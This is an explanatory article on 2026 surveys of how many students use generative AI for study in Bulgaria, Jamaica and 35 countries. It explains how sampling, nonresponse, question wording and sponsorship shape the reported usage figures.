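# How many students use AI for study: what the surveys of 2026 found

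## The July 2026 reports and how to read a usage figure

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that produces text, code or images on request. Ministries, universities and companies have surveyed young people about how much they use it for study, and in 2026 several of these surveys found usage rates above 90%. The press reported three sets of results around the start of July.

The Bulgarian figure came out on 30 June, when the Sofia newspaper Сега reported in *Само 6,5% от учениците са се научили как да ползват ИИ* (2026) that nearly 95% of school pupils use AI for study. News.bg repeated the figure on 5 July in *Близо 95% от учениците в България използват изкуствен интелект* (2026).

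The Gleaner's *Copy, paste, repeat?* (2026), published in Jamaica on 5 July, reported that 96% of secondary pupils and 100% of tertiary students use generative AI for academic tasks. The figures come from Paul Golding and Tiou Clarke of the University of Technology, Jamaica. The newspaper did not print the number of respondents or the question they were asked.

*AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026*, from the Digital Education Council, a membership organisation for higher education, covers 35 countries and reports that 88% of students and 77% of faculty use AI. For the US and Canada alone, the figures are 65% and 54%. The Council presented the results online on 23 June. By 10 July, the American news site The College Fix had used both worldwide figures in a headline, *Nearly 90% of students, 77% of faculty use AI*, without saying they were worldwide.

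### What the software does for someone studying

Kcamoni Henry, a 17-year-old at a Jamaican high school, told The Gleaner that he began by copying his homework questions into ChatGPT, which answered all of them. After he was penalized for plagiarism, he started asking the software to show how it reached an answer and then writing the work in his own words. If asked only whether he uses AI for homework, Henry would have answered yes both before and after the change.

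OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, "more than three years ago", as The Gleaner's editorial *AI policy for schools* (7 July 2026) put it. A pupil aged 14 in July 2026 was ten or eleven when ChatGPT came out.

### One class, three shares

In an invented class of 30 pupils, two have never used generative AI for schoolwork and 14 use it every week. The other 14 have tried it, some only once, a year ago, out of curiosity. This term nine pupils, seven of the weekly users and two of the other 14, used it for work that the teacher marked.

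| Question to the class | Pupils who say yes | Share of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Have you ever used AI for study? | 28 | 93% |
| Do you use AI for study every week? | 14 | 47% |
| Did you use AI in marked work this term? | 9 | 30% |

All of these shares are correct. The 93% is the share of pupils who have ever used AI. It includes those who tried it once and gave up, so it can't fall in a class that stays together. The 30% is the share who used AI in assessed work, which bears most directly on grades. It doesn't measure cheating, because some teachers allow AI in assessed work.

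A percentage also depends on which students it is a share of. Nine pupils are 30% of the class but 32% of the 28 who have ever used AI. The Digital Education Council's percentages for particular purposes, such as searching for information or drafting, include only students who said they use AI for learning, so readers cannot compare them directly with percentages of all students.

Real surveys show the same spread, and a headline could accurately use any of the figures. *Изследване на организационната, технологичната и педагогическата готовност за интеграция на изкуствен интелект* (Африканов и Ленкова [Afrikanov and Lenkova], 2026), a Bulgarian study of schools' readiness to integrate AI, asked pupils how often they use AI for study and offered four answers, from "never" to "every day". Of these pupils, 94.7% gave an answer other than "never", and 47.6% said they use it several times a week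 or more. In an Italian survey of secondary pupils, which Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI* summarises, 94% use AI at least occasionally, 84% use it for their studies and 62% use it weekly or daily, whatever the purpose.

The Council asked a yes-or-no question: "Have you used / are you using AI in your learning?" Because it covers both past and present use, the 88% would include a student who tried a chatbot once in 2023 as well as one who opens a chatbot every morning.

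### Whom the surveyors reached

A population is the whole group that a figure should describe, such as all school pupils in Bulgaria. In a random sample, each member of the population had a known chance of selection. Surveyors get one by drawing names from a full register, or by drawing schools first and then pupils within them. An open sample consists of whoever answered an invitation, such as a link that a university emails to everyone or a call for schools to volunteer. The chance of selection is unknown in an open sample, however many people answer.

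The Bulgarian survey used an open sample. Schools took part voluntarily, and Африканов and Ленкова state that their results do not statistically represent all the schools in the country. BNR's *95% of Bulgarian students use AI for learning purposes* (2026) presented the figure as one for students "in Bulgaria" and did not mention that the sample was voluntary.

Surveyors can correct some imbalances by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population. Suppose that older and younger students each make up half of a university, but 800 of 1,000 answers come from the older half. If 96% of the older respondents and 80% of the younger ones use AI, the raw share is 92.8%. When the surveyor counts each older student's answer as 0.625 of an answer and each younger student's as 2.5, the share falls to 88%. This works only for imbalances that the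 surveyor can measure. If the younger students who replied are more likely to use AI than those who didn't, counting each of their answers as 2.5 also increases the effect of that error on the result.

Pooled averages further complicate international surveys because they count every response equally, so the groups that sent the most responses have the most influence. For example, 9,000 responses from one country at 95% and 1,000 from another at 65% give a pooled average of 92%, although the mean of the two countries is 80%. The Digital Education Council's 88% may well be weighted towards Latin America in this way. Its *AI in Higher Education LATAM Survey 2026* (2026) gathered over 30,000 responses there, and the Council lists that survey among the foundations of its global report. If the global total of 45,398 includes those responses, as seems likely, about two-thirds of the total came from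 Latin America.

### The margin of error

Even a perfect random sample misses the true share by a little, because chance decides who is in it. The 95% margin of error measures how much:

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

Here p is the share in the sample, written as a fraction, and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a sample's share and the true one. In a bell curve, 95% of the area lies within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. If surveyors drew many samples and put this margin around each result, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true share.

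At p = 0.95, p(1−p) is 0.0475. The margin is then about 0.4 percentage points for the 10,038 pupils in the Bulgarian survey and about 1.3 points for a sample of 1,054. Nearly ten times as many respondents make the margin only about three times narrower, because it shrinks with the square root of n.

The formula doesn't work for a result of 100%. If every respondent says yes, p(1−p) is zero, so the margin is zero whether 20 people answered or 2,000. The "rule of three" is a better guide. If all n respondents say yes, the true share could still be as low as about 1 − 3/n, which is 90% for 30 respondents and 99% for 300. We can't do this calculation for the Jamaican students without knowing n.

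The formula also assumes that surveyors selected each respondent separately. The Bulgarian pupils came from 62 schools, an average of 162 per school, and schoolmates tend to be alike because they share teachers, rules and friends. The usual correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + (m−1)ρ), where m is the number of pupils per school and ρ is the correlation between the answers of two schoolmates. If ρ is 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, the margin triples to about 1.3 points. Ten thousand pupils would then give roughly the same precision as 1,100 selected individually.

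All of this applies only to chance error in random samples. A margin of 0.4 points has no clear meaning for an open sample, where the larger danger is that people who never reply may differ from those who do.

### The people who do not answer

Suppose that surveyors invite 25,095 students and that 40% of them, or 10,038, answer. Of those who answer, 95% use AI. Of those who stay silent, only 60% do. The true share among everyone invited is then

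0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.38 + 0.36 = 0.74

or 74%. The survey would report 95%, give or take 0.4 points, and be wrong by 21. That error equals the silent fraction multiplied by the gap between the two groups, 0.60 × 35 points, and n appears nowhere in it. Inviting ten times as many students would shrink the margin and leave the error where it was.

The 60% is an assumption, because surveyors rarely know how people who did not reply would have answered. The true share could be anywhere from 38%, if none of them used AI, to 98%, if all of them did. When most people do not reply, the answers alone are weak evidence of the true share.

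Whether this error makes the figures too high or too low is a matter of judgement. People who like AI are probably more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it, and Африканов and Ленкова warn that more engaged people and schools may have taken part more often. But heavy users who fear punishment have a reason to stay silent.

### What respondents admit to

The three July reports all rely on self-reported use rather than records of use. People forget what they did, and they differ over what counts as "using AI". For example, some pupils would count reading the AI-written summary above a list of search results, and others would not.

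Students also tend to give answers that make them look good, which is called social desirability bias. Alex Kale, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told The Hechinger Report that students do not want their peers to think they are dishonest or unable to do the work. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) examined whether this tendency could explain why survey estimates of AI use differ by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting. They asked students about their peers' use as well as their own.

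Another way around the problem is the list experiment. Researchers split respondents at random into two groups. One group sees a list of harmless statements, and the other sees the same list plus the sensitive one. Respondents report how many statements are true of them, but not which ones. If the first group averages 1.6 and the second 1.9, the difference of 0.3 implies that about 30% of respondents do the sensitive thing. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used such a list with Vietnamese undergraduates and found almost three times as much AI cheating as students admitted when asked directly.

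Shame may not always lead people to underreport their AI use. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the interviewer suggested that employees whose bosses want them to use AI might exaggerate how much they use it, and Alex Imas, one of Kale's co-authors, agreed that context matters. A pupil in a school that promotes AI could be in a similar position.

How much students under-report their AI use depends heavily on the question. When 95% say they use AI at all, at most 5% can be hiding it. Many more could be hiding its use in marked work, which 30% admit to and where an honest answer could do a student the most harm.

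### Who paid for the survey

A sponsor can influence what surveyors ask, whom they invite and which number leads the press release, and may be able to withhold an unwelcome result. BTA's *Bulgarian Software Association Report Looks at Schools’ Readiness for AI* (2026) explains that the Bulgarian ministry of education commissioned its study from BASSCOM, the national association of software companies. The study recommends, among other things, that schools get centralised or officially approved AI tools, a market in which software companies have an interest. The Digital Education Council ends its report with several pages on the benefits of membership. Coursera (2026), which sells online courses, found that over 95% of the faculty and students it surveyed in five countries used AI in education, and called AI "effectively ubiquitous" in higher education.

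An interest of this kind is a good reason to read the method closely, but it does not by itself make a figure wrong. Африканов and Ленкова themselves wrote the most damaging caveat about the Bulgarian sample, and the Digital Education Council published the 65% for the US and Canada even though it does not support a claim of universal adoption. A university with nothing to sell can send out a link, get replies from 40% of its students and be wrong by the same 21 points. The better check is whether surveyors with a different sponsor, or none, get a similar share when they ask a random sample a similar question.

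## Bulgaria: nearly 95% of school pupils

The 95% figure comes from one question in a wider study of schools' readiness for AI, which the software association BASSCOM carried out for the Ministry of Education and Science. Between December 2025 and February 2026, BASSCOM's researchers gave pupils, teachers and school managers separate questionnaires. They also held 12 focus groups. Африканов and Ленкова completed the final report in March 2026, and the education minister, Georgi Valchev, presented the results in Sofia on 30 June.

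### Who answered

The researchers aimed for the widest possible geographical spread among schools that volunteered. They surveyed 10,038 pupils at 62 schools in 25 of Bulgaria's 28 regions, though 42% of the pupils were in Sofia city, Varna and Plovdiv. Африканов and Ленкова do not state how many schools BASSCOM invited, how the schools chose pupils or how many pupils declined, so readers can't calculate the response rate.

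The figure of nearly 95% is best read as applying to teenagers, who made up most of the sample. About 64% of the pupils were aged 14 to 17 and another 12% were 18 or over. Only 4.3% were under 12, although Bulgarian children start school at about seven. The report does not break down AI use by age. Roughly 530 pupils said they never use AI for study and roughly 430 were under 12, so it is possible that no child under 12 in the sample used it.

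The sample may also contain too many technology enthusiasts, but that can't explain the result. In the previous 12 months, 22.8% of the pupils had taken part in a club, project or other activity related to technology or AI. Even if all the pupils who answered "never" were among the other 7,747, 93% of that group would still be users. This calculation doesn't account for schools that didn't take part or pupils who didn't answer the questionnaire.

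Of the 210 people surveyed, 40 were head teachers, 106 were deputy heads, and the rest included accountants, IT managers and secretaries. Сега and BNR both incorrectly reported that all 210 were school principals.

### How often, with what and for what

Asked how often they use AI for study, 5.3% of pupils answered "never", 47.0% "sometimes", 29.2% "several times a week" and 18.4% "every day". "Sometimes" could mean once a term or every weekend. The report does not include the questionnaire, so the exact wording of the question and any definition of AI that the pupils saw are unpublished.

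When asked which AI tools they use, 5.2% of pupils said none, which is consistent with the figure of nearly 95%. ChatGPT was the most common at 88.5%, followed by Google Gemini at 61.1% and the AI functions of Canva, a design program, at 33.1%. 10.6% used BgGPT, a Bulgarian-language model from the Sofia institute INSAIT.

Pupils also rated statements about how they use AI from 1 to 5, where 4 and 5 meant agreement.

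| What pupils use AI for | Average rating | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| To get ideas | 3.73 | not published |
| To improve texts | 3.43 | not published |
| To understand lessons more easily | 3.25 | not published |
| To solve a task faster or with less effort | 3.00 | 37.4% |
| To do tasks instead of me | 2.66 | 26.4% |
| I prefer AI to solve the task instead of me | 2.44 | 21.8% |

So about a quarter of the pupils admit to handing tasks over to the software. The statements don't separate ordinary homework from marked work, and the report gives no share for use in assessed work. When pupils described in their own words how AI had helped them most, about 22% of the usable answers concerned explanations and about 19% solving problems, mainly in science and mathematics. In the focus groups, some pupils described photographing test questions and getting answers during the test. Six groups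 of pupils are enough to show that this happens, but too few to show how often.

Африканов and Ленкова see the greatest risk among daily users, who scored 3.56 on an index of handing work over to AI, against 1.60 for pupils who never use it. Daily users also scored lowest on self-regulation, but this adds less evidence than it seems to, because two of the three statements averaged in that index are the last two in the table with the scale reversed. A pupil who hands over more work therefore gets a lower self-regulation score almost automatically. The researchers questioned everyone only once, so they can't tell whether frequent use leads pupils to hand work over or pupils who want to avoid work use AI more often.

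AI tools helped process the report's statistics and draw its charts. A few averages differ slightly between the main text and the appendices. For example, teachers' "organisational readiness" is 3.85 in one place and 3.87 in another. The figures for how often pupils use AI are the same throughout.

### Where pupils learned it

Most pupils (56.0%) taught themselves to use AI. Another 18.3% learned from friends, 16.6% from TikTok or YouTube, 6.5% from school or teachers and 2.6% from parents.

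Сега reported the 6.5% in its headline as the share of pupils who had learned to use AI at school. But the five shares add up to 100%, which suggests that each pupil could give only one answer. A pupil who began alone and later had lessons would probably count as self-taught. When given a separate statement, 26.9% agreed that they study AI specifically in at least one subject. The 6.5% is therefore closer to the share who learned mainly at school, and some of the other 93.5% have also had lessons on AI.

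Schools seem to have done less to explain how pupils may use AI. Only 24.7% of pupils said that their school has rules on using AI for study, 21.8% said that it has none, and 53.5% were not sure. Among the managers, just 38.6% agreed that their school has internal rules on AI. Some of the unsure pupils may attend schools that have rules but have not explained them.

### What teachers know and do

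Африканов and Ленкова do not report what share of the 1,767 teachers use AI, so the pupils' 95% cannot be compared with a figure for teachers. On a scale from 1 to 5, the teachers gave an average rating of 4.20 to four statements about their AI literacy: that they know what AI is, know various tools, understand how AI works and where its limits lie, and know how to use it in their job. The researchers did not test any of this, so Сега's report that teachers have basic AI literacy is based on the teachers' opinion of themselves.

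The average for teaching practice was lower, at 3.62. The real gap is probably wider, because two of the nine "practice" statements are about knowledge. Teachers gave themselves 4.47 for knowing the risks of AI and 4.23 for knowing which tasks are unsuitable for it. Without those two statements, the average falls to about 3.4. Fewer than half of the teachers said they feel confident managing pupils' use of AI in class (45.6%) or show pupils how to check AI output critically (49.1%). Teachers with up to five years' experience averaged 3.83 for practice, and those with more than 20 years averaged 3.39.

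Teachers mostly described using AI before lessons. Of the usable answers about their most frequent uses, 39.1% mentioned creating tasks and exercises, 32.5% mentioned planning lessons and materials, and only 6.9% mentioned assessment and feedback.

Pupils rated the school internet 2.86 out of 5, while teachers rated it 4.27 and managers 4.49. The groups may have had different rooms and devices in mind, but such a large difference between people at the same schools is a reason to treat their ratings of their own skill with some caution.

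### For and against in the staff room

Mihail Andreev, a teacher quoted by News.bg, sees AI as a help with work and repetitive tasks, but not as something to rely on alone. Other Bulgarian educators have expressed similar views. For *Multilingualism and AI*, Tsvetkova and Stoicheva interviewed ten educators and researchers in the first half of 2025. They generally found that AI saves time, supports language learning and makes translation easier, but worried about over-reliance, weaker critical thinking, superficial learning, errors and the dominance of English-language content. All ten had replied to an email invitation, so the interviews show a range of opinions but not how common each one is.

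In BASSCOM's focus groups, teachers welcomed relief from reports, letters and other paperwork. Some feared losing authority or looking incompetent in front of pupils who know the software better than they do. Their most serious complaint was that homework and written tests no longer reliably show what a pupil can do alone. Teachers were considering oral defences, tasks that require a personal contribution and checks on how a pupil had reached an answer. They also wanted the right to grade a pupil on the defence, whether the pupil had copied from AI or another person.

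### What BASSCOM recommends and what the ministry has done

Alexander Angelov of BASSCOM told reporters that targeted training for head teachers and teachers matters most at the moment, according to News.bg. Африканов and Ленкова want training to focus on designing tasks, assessing pupils and managing AI in class, with separate provision for long-serving teachers. They also want each school to have a written policy of two or three pages and a person or team responsible for AI, and they want pupils to help write the rules. Under their proposal, the ministry would supply a national framework and a bank of model tasks, including some that require drafts, portfolios or oral defences.

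Dobroslav Dimitrov, also of BASSCOM, compared working with AI to learning to read and write, and argued that teachers should set homework assuming that pupils will use it. In the same television interview, which Focus News reported on 1 July 2026, he called AI harmful when people use it like Google, as a search engine that gives a ready answer.

BASSCOM, whose members sell software, recommends approved AI tools, and schools do seem to want them. When managers described in their own words what support they needed from the ministry and other institutions, 28.9% of those who gave a usable answer mentioned central licences or approved tools, while 44.5% mentioned training, the most common theme. BASSCOM's team sorted the answers into themes itself, but if it had been trying to promote licences above all, training would probably not have come first.

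The ministry's guidelines on AI in schools (МОН, 2024) cover principles, risks and prohibited uses, and include advice for head teachers. They are not binding, according to the education newspaper Аз-буки. In 2024 the ministry also started a pilot with Google, which brought tools such as Gemini into more than 200 schools. When BASSCOM questioned pupils almost two years after the guidelines came out, only a quarter knew of any rules at their school.

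By the time Valchev presented the survey, the ministry had also proposed a vision for AI in schools, an AI literacy framework and curriculum changes, according to Сега. Valchev said that teachers would lead the introduction of AI and that the system should give them clear rules and support. Mediapool's *Нова платформа ще дава на учителите уроци за STEM и изкуствен интелект* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the ministry's online platform began offering teachers more than 100 free lessons, projects and other resources on AI and STEM. Ready-made lessons could help narrow the gap between what teachers know and what they do in class, but they don't settle what pupils may use for homework.

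### Checking the 95% against other surveys

An April 2025 survey of Bulgarian pupils, parents and teachers by a school for the creative industries also suggests very high use. BNR's *AI helps personalise learning in Bulgarian schools* called the survey nationally representative and reported that, according to teachers, more than 85% of students do homework and study with digital assistants. This is weak support for the 95%, because teachers can only estimate what pupils do at home. They may miss pupils who hide their use, or suspect pupils who did the work themselves.

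Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, provides a more independent check. Each year, national statistical offices ask random samples of people aged 16 to 74 about their internet use. They now also ask about generative AI, including whether people use it for formal education. Even if BASSCOM's figure is right, the survey's results for young people should be well below 95%, for three reasons.

The two surveys cover different ages. Only 45% of BASSCOM's pupils were 16 or over, while Eurostat's usual group of young people is aged 16 to 24 and includes many who have left education. They count in the total although they have no schoolwork to use AI for. Eurostat also asks about the previous three months, while BASSCOM's answer "sometimes" has no time limit. A random sample of households also reaches young people whose schools would not have volunteered.

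Age and wording alone can produce a large difference. Suppose that 70% of a country's 16-to-24-year-olds are still studying, and that 80% of those students used generative AI for their studies in the past three months. The share of the whole age group is then

0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56

or 56%, even if 95% of the students use AI at least sometimes. A Eurostat figure of 50% or 60% would therefore not disprove the Bulgarian result. A fair comparison would take only people aged 16 and over who are still at school, and ask both groups about the same period. BASSCOM could supply part of this by publishing its answers by age.

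## Jamaica: near-universal use in schools and universities

Jamaica's figures of 96% for secondary pupils and 100% for tertiary students are slightly higher than Bulgaria's, but Paul Golding and Tiou Clarke of the University of Technology, Jamaica, have published far less about their methods. Of the faculty who responded, 86.7% use AI tools to prepare classes and for other professional tasks, according to The Gleaner.

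The Jamaica Observer (2026) reported that Golding and Clarke were due to present research on students, academics and employees at a UTech symposium on 12 May 2026. Our Today's *PwC Jamaica Says Universities to Prioritise AI Fluency and Critical Thinking* (2026) confirmed that they had presented findings on faculty and students "across tertiary institutions". The respondents therefore came from more than one university or college, but neither outlet named the institutions. Neither mentioned school pupils, so the origin of the 96% is even less clear.

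The two researchers don't seem to have published a paper. The number of respondents, the wording of the questions and how they chose respondents are not public. The sample size can't be worked out from the percentages, since 86.7% could be 13 teachers out of 15 or 867 out of 1,000. "Academic tasks" could mean anything from looking up a definition to having the software write an essay.

### What a result of 100% can show

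The rule of three, which puts the limit for non-users at about 3/n when all n respondents are users, comes from a short calculation. Suppose that a share q of all students don't use AI and that surveyors choose n students at random. Each student is a user with probability 1 − q, so the probability that all n are users is

(1 − q)ⁿ

The usual 95% limit is the value of q that makes this probability 5%. If the true share of non-users were larger, fewer than 1 in 20 samples would contain no non-users. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n.

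With 100 students, up to 3% of the population could be non-users. The approximation slightly overestimates the limit for small samples. For 20 students it gives 15%, while the exact limit is 14%. So a unanimous result from even a small random sample would be good evidence that a large majority of students use AI.

Similarity between classmates weakens the result, as it does in the Bulgarian survey. If 300 students came from ten classes of 30, and the correlation between classmates' answers were again 0.05, the sample would be only as precise as one of about 122 students chosen separately. The limit would then rise from 1% to about 2.5%.

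All of this applies only if the sample was random. If Golding and Clarke used an online form, for example, students who avoid digital tools may have been less likely to fill it in, so there could be many non-users even if 100% of respondents reported using AI.

The 100% may also be a rounded figure. The Gleaner's *‘AI not the problem’* (2026), published three weeks after the first report, reported use by "almost all tertiary students surveyed". Both versions could be right, because with one non-user in a sample of more than 200, the share of users still rounds to 100%. The newspaper's July editorial applied the 100% to university and college students in general, which a sample of unknown origin can't support.

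The main question about the 96% figure is which schools took part. Anniona Jones, who heads the Jamaica Association of Principals of Secondary Schools, said in the Jamaica Observer's *Teachers losing confidence in homework as AI use grows* (2026) that some schools struggle with electricity in the classroom and have very little technology. At her own school, Haile Selassie High School, pupils are more likely to use AI to edit videos and design posters than to do assignments. At other schools, pupils photograph worksheets, upload them and hand in the copied answers within minutes.

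If the researchers reached mostly well-equipped schools, 96% is too high an estimate for the country. If, for example, a fifth of pupils attend schools like those left out and 70% of those pupils use AI, the national share would still be about 91%.

### Teenagers with and without disabilities

A separate survey, the 2025 Teens and Technology Report, gives a similar figure. UTech and the Broadcasting Commission of Jamaica launched the report on 22 January 2026. Golding led this research too, and his college had surveyed Jamaican teenagers about technology in 2018. The new edition was the first to include blind and deaf students. The Gleaner's *CXC urges parents, teachers to guide ethical AI use* (2026) gives the shares in the first two rows below, and the third row is calculated from them.

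| | Without disabilities | Deaf | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not use AI | 6% | 20% | 30% |
| Use ChatGPT at least once a day | 69% | 54% | 20% |
| Daily ChatGPT users as a share of those who use AI | 73% | 68% | 29% |

Deaf teenagers who use AI are almost as likely to open ChatGPT every day as users without disabilities. The daily figure for all deaf teenagers is lower mostly because more of them don't use AI. Fewer blind teenagers use AI, and fewer than a third of those users open ChatGPT daily. This could be because software works badly with screen readers, or because blind teenagers lack suitable devices or training, but the published figures don't distinguish between these causes.

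The number of blind and deaf respondents is not public either, and it may have been small. With a random sample of 20 blind teenagers, a result of 30% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Even then, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 69% and 20% in daily use, but it could easily explain the difference between 20% and 30% in the share of non-users.

Among teenagers without disabilities, 94% use AI, which is close to the 96% of secondary pupils in the other study and to Bulgaria's 94.7%. Golding worked on both Jamaican studies and neither sample is open to inspection, so the agreement between their figures is weaker support than it would be if different teams had produced them. Including blind and deaf pupils hardly changes the overall share. If they made up 1% of all teenagers and 30% of them didn't use AI, the share of teenagers who don't use AI would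 rise from 6% to 6.2%.

The daily figures are harder to compare. In Bulgaria 18.4% of pupils said they use AI every day, against 69% in Jamaica, but the Bulgarian question was about study. The Jamaican figure is for ChatGPT and, as reported, is not limited to study, so it could include pupils who use it to make posters or ask for advice.

Most of the teenagers believe that AI doesn't affect their creativity or critical thinking. Golding said this contradicts existing research suggesting that AI use can harm both. The contradiction is only partial, because evidence that AI can do harm doesn't establish that it has harmed these teenagers. But they are poorly placed to judge, since they can't see how well they would think without it. Experiments that compare learning with and without AI are better evidence than their opinion. In what The Gleaner calls a second study, Golding found that 50% to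 60% of high-school students think AI improves their mental acuity.

Alexander Ashley, a 15-year-old at Jonathan Grant High School, told the newspaper that he relied heavily on AI for take-home assignments in his first term of grade 10. He did very well in them, but his final grades were much worse. He now uses AI to comment on work he has already written, summarise documents and set him practice tests, and says his results have gradually improved. A Kingston English teacher, whom the newspaper calls Tanya Sharpe, stopped setting written homework and moved long pieces of writing into class about two years ago. She finds that more of her students take a long time to process information and become frustrated. These accounts support Golding's worry, but neither can separate the effect of AI from that of other changes.

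### A much lower figure for adults

Adults in the region seem to use AI far less. StarApple AI found that 13% of Caribbean adults aged 18 to 65 use generative AI, the Jamaica Observer (2026) reported on 1 May. The newspaper gave no sample size, list of countries or method. Adrian Dunkley, who leads the company and was the lead researcher, concluded that the region needs better governance, training and redesigned processes, and an AI company could profit from such work.

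Besides the 13%, the report says that about 8.2% of "Caribbean people" actively use generative AI. The two figures would agree if adults aged 18 to 65 made up 63% of the population and nobody older or younger used AI. StarApple may have calculated the lower figure on that assumption, but the assumption can't be true if almost every secondary pupil uses AI.

There are also two world figures, 55% of adults and 16.3% of people. The second matches an estimate by Microsoft. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) explains that the company estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI from anonymised data on the use of its own products, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts this share at 17.8% for the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3%, and at 31.3%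 in the United States. The Caribbean's 13% is only a little below 16.3%, so the Observer's headline that the region trails the world depends mainly on the 55% figure.

Most tertiary students are adults, so the estimates that 13% of adults and 100% of tertiary students use AI cover some of the same people. If tertiary students made up a tenth of Caribbean adults and all of them used AI, they would account for 10 of the 13 percentage points, and only about 3% of other adults would use it. That 3% is hard to reconcile with another StarApple figure, that 19% of the region's micro, small and medium-sized businesses have adopted generative AI. Students very likely use AI more than other adults do, but the 13% figure is too poorly documented to measure the gap.

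In July, StarApple published further research, this time on Jamaica and with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Jamaica Observer reported that homework help was the largest use, at 8.2% of AI conversations, and that education as a whole accounted for 17.4%, compared with 9.3% in the United States. The 8.2% matches the figure from May only by coincidence, as the two measure different things. July's figure is a share of conversations, so a pupil who asks for help ten times counts ten times, and it doesn't measure how many pupils ask for help.

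A University of the West Indies survey of the public is better documented, though it addressed a different question. It covered 1,072 Jamaicans across all 14 parishes between October and December 2025. Only 6% had formal training in AI, the Jamaica Observer (2026) reported. Many pupils' parents therefore probably can't tell them much about using it well.

### The Caribbean Examinations Council's rule

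Sharpe said that her school has no clear AI policy and that its teachers rely on the standards of the Caribbean Examinations Council (CXC). The council sets the main school-leaving examinations in the English-speaking Caribbean: the Caribbean Secondary Education Certificate (CSEC), which pupils usually take at about 16, and the Caribbean Advanced Proficiency Examination (CAPE), which follows it. For nearly 50 years, part of the grade has come from school-based assessments, which are projects and other coursework that pupils' own teachers mark.

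Under the rule in force in January 2026, pupils could use AI in these assessments to find ideas and improve their work, but not to generate a whole submission. They had to declare and reference their use, and the council set strict penalties for misuse. Eduardo Ali, its deputy chief executive, said teachers needed training because they would have to manage the declarations.

The rule came from CXC's *Responsible Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework*, which the council's governors approved in December 2024. The framework requires originality in all work that counts towards a grade and asks for proper citation of AI-generated material. Its own reference list includes a prompt to Microsoft's Copilot asking for a public policy on AI in Caribbean schools. In November 2024, the council asked 16 education ministries in the region about their own AI policies. None had one, and 11 had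 not started. Jamaica's ministry planned to include AI in a wider policy on digital data.

The rule didn't last long. On 16 July 2026 the council announced that it would phase out school-based assessments in non-practical subjects, including mathematics, English, Caribbean history and information technology. Pupils will instead take Paper 032, an existing alternative completed under exam conditions. The change applies to CAPE from May–June 2027. For CSEC, schools can choose between school-based assessment and Paper 032 in 2027 and must use Paper 032 from 2028, according to The Gleaner's *CXC to phase out traditional SBA for most CSEC, CAPE subjects* (2026). Practical subjects such as music, visual arts and agricultural science will keep coursework, with stricter moderation.

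Nicole Manning, the council's director of operations, said in a statement reproduced in Radio Cayman's *CXC Press Release* (2026) that under the new principle, pupils may use AI to prepare but must show what they can do without it in an examination room. When someone submits AI-written coursework as their own, she said, the council can't be certain whose work it is assessing.

Pupils will receive their topics about a month ahead and may bring reference notes, so AI will still have some influence on the result. A pupil could ask a chatbot for a model answer, copy the main points into the notes and expand them in the room. That pupil would still have to write the answer unaided, which a declaration on a coursework form cannot guarantee.

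### Limits, declarations and a national policy

Christopher Christie, a doctoral candidate specialising in AI, thinks the council has taken Caribbean education backwards. He accepts that its qualifications must be credible but argues that more examination rooms won't prepare young people for jobs in which they will use AI. He proposes an "AI-Transparent SBA", in which pupils declare whether they used AI and that use is a visible part of the assessment.

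His proposal shares a weakness with the January rule, because both depend on pupils telling the truth about something that could lose them marks. An oral defence would help. The Gleaner's *AI and integrity of exams* (2026) reports that Denmark now requires about 9,000 upper-secondary students to defend a major written paper, and that British examination boards allow teachers to question pupils about unsupervised coursework. Such checks would let schools keep the long project, but at 15 minutes per pupil, a class of 30 would need seven and a half hours in each subject.

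The Jamaica Teachers' Association calls the reforms necessary but incomplete. In The Gleaner's *JTA calls for national AI policy after CXC overhauls SBA framework* (2026), the association says the council was largely unprepared and misuse also affects homework, internal examinations and university work. It wants the education ministry to write a national policy with teachers, parents, students and specialists. It also worries that unequal access to devices, reliable internet and trained teachers will widen gaps. A usage rate of 96% doesn't remove that worry, because a pupil who occasionally borrows a phone and one who has a laptop and a paid subscription both count as users.

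Educators disagree more about younger children. Mark Malabver, the association's president, and Linvern Wright, a former head of the secondary principals' association, want to limit these children's access to tablets and other digital technology in the classroom. The Gleaner considers overuse of such technology hardly a problem in Jamaica's primary schools now, but wants the ministry to examine both overuse and AI. Jones, the current head of the principals' association, compares the debate with earlier fears about calculators and says schools are not against AI. Some schools have nevertheless banned smartwatches, and many teachers now give the harder work in class, where they can watch pupils do it.

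Daniel Coore, a computer scientist at the University of the West Indies, said at the May symposium that no fixed policy could keep pace with the technology, so his university had adopted a flexible framework. The Gleaner's editors think universities may be able to set their own policies, but want a single clear policy for schools, which share national curricula and standardised tests.

In August the editors acknowledged that there is no data on how much Jamaican students use AI to cheat. The UTech figures don't measure this either, because they count permitted and forbidden use together. The council could learn more by anonymously asking a random sample of candidates what they used AI for in their last school-based assessment, but it would have to do so before most of that coursework ends in 2028.

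## The Digital Education Council survey of 35 countries

The Digital Education Council's figure of 88% covers far more countries than the Bulgarian and Jamaican figures. The Council doesn't state how many respondents came from each region, but readers can work this out from other numbers it published.

### The Council and its surveys

SuperCharger Ventures, an accelerator for education-technology companies, founded the Council in 2024 with more than a dozen universities. Its chief executive, Alessandro Di Lullo, said at the time that it was expanding its advisory services for universities and companies (Lucariello, 2024, *Global Digital Education Council Established*). The Council's membership page, *Empowering institutions to lead in the future of learning*, reports over 160 member institutions. Members get briefings, research and a say in the standards the Council promotes.

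On its *About Us* page, the Digital Education Council describes its member institutions as committed to driving AI adoption in higher education. The Council therefore has an interest in finding that AI use is widespread and that universities need help with it. Its members may also use AI more than other universities do, which could skew the results because the Council relies on members and partners to reach respondents.

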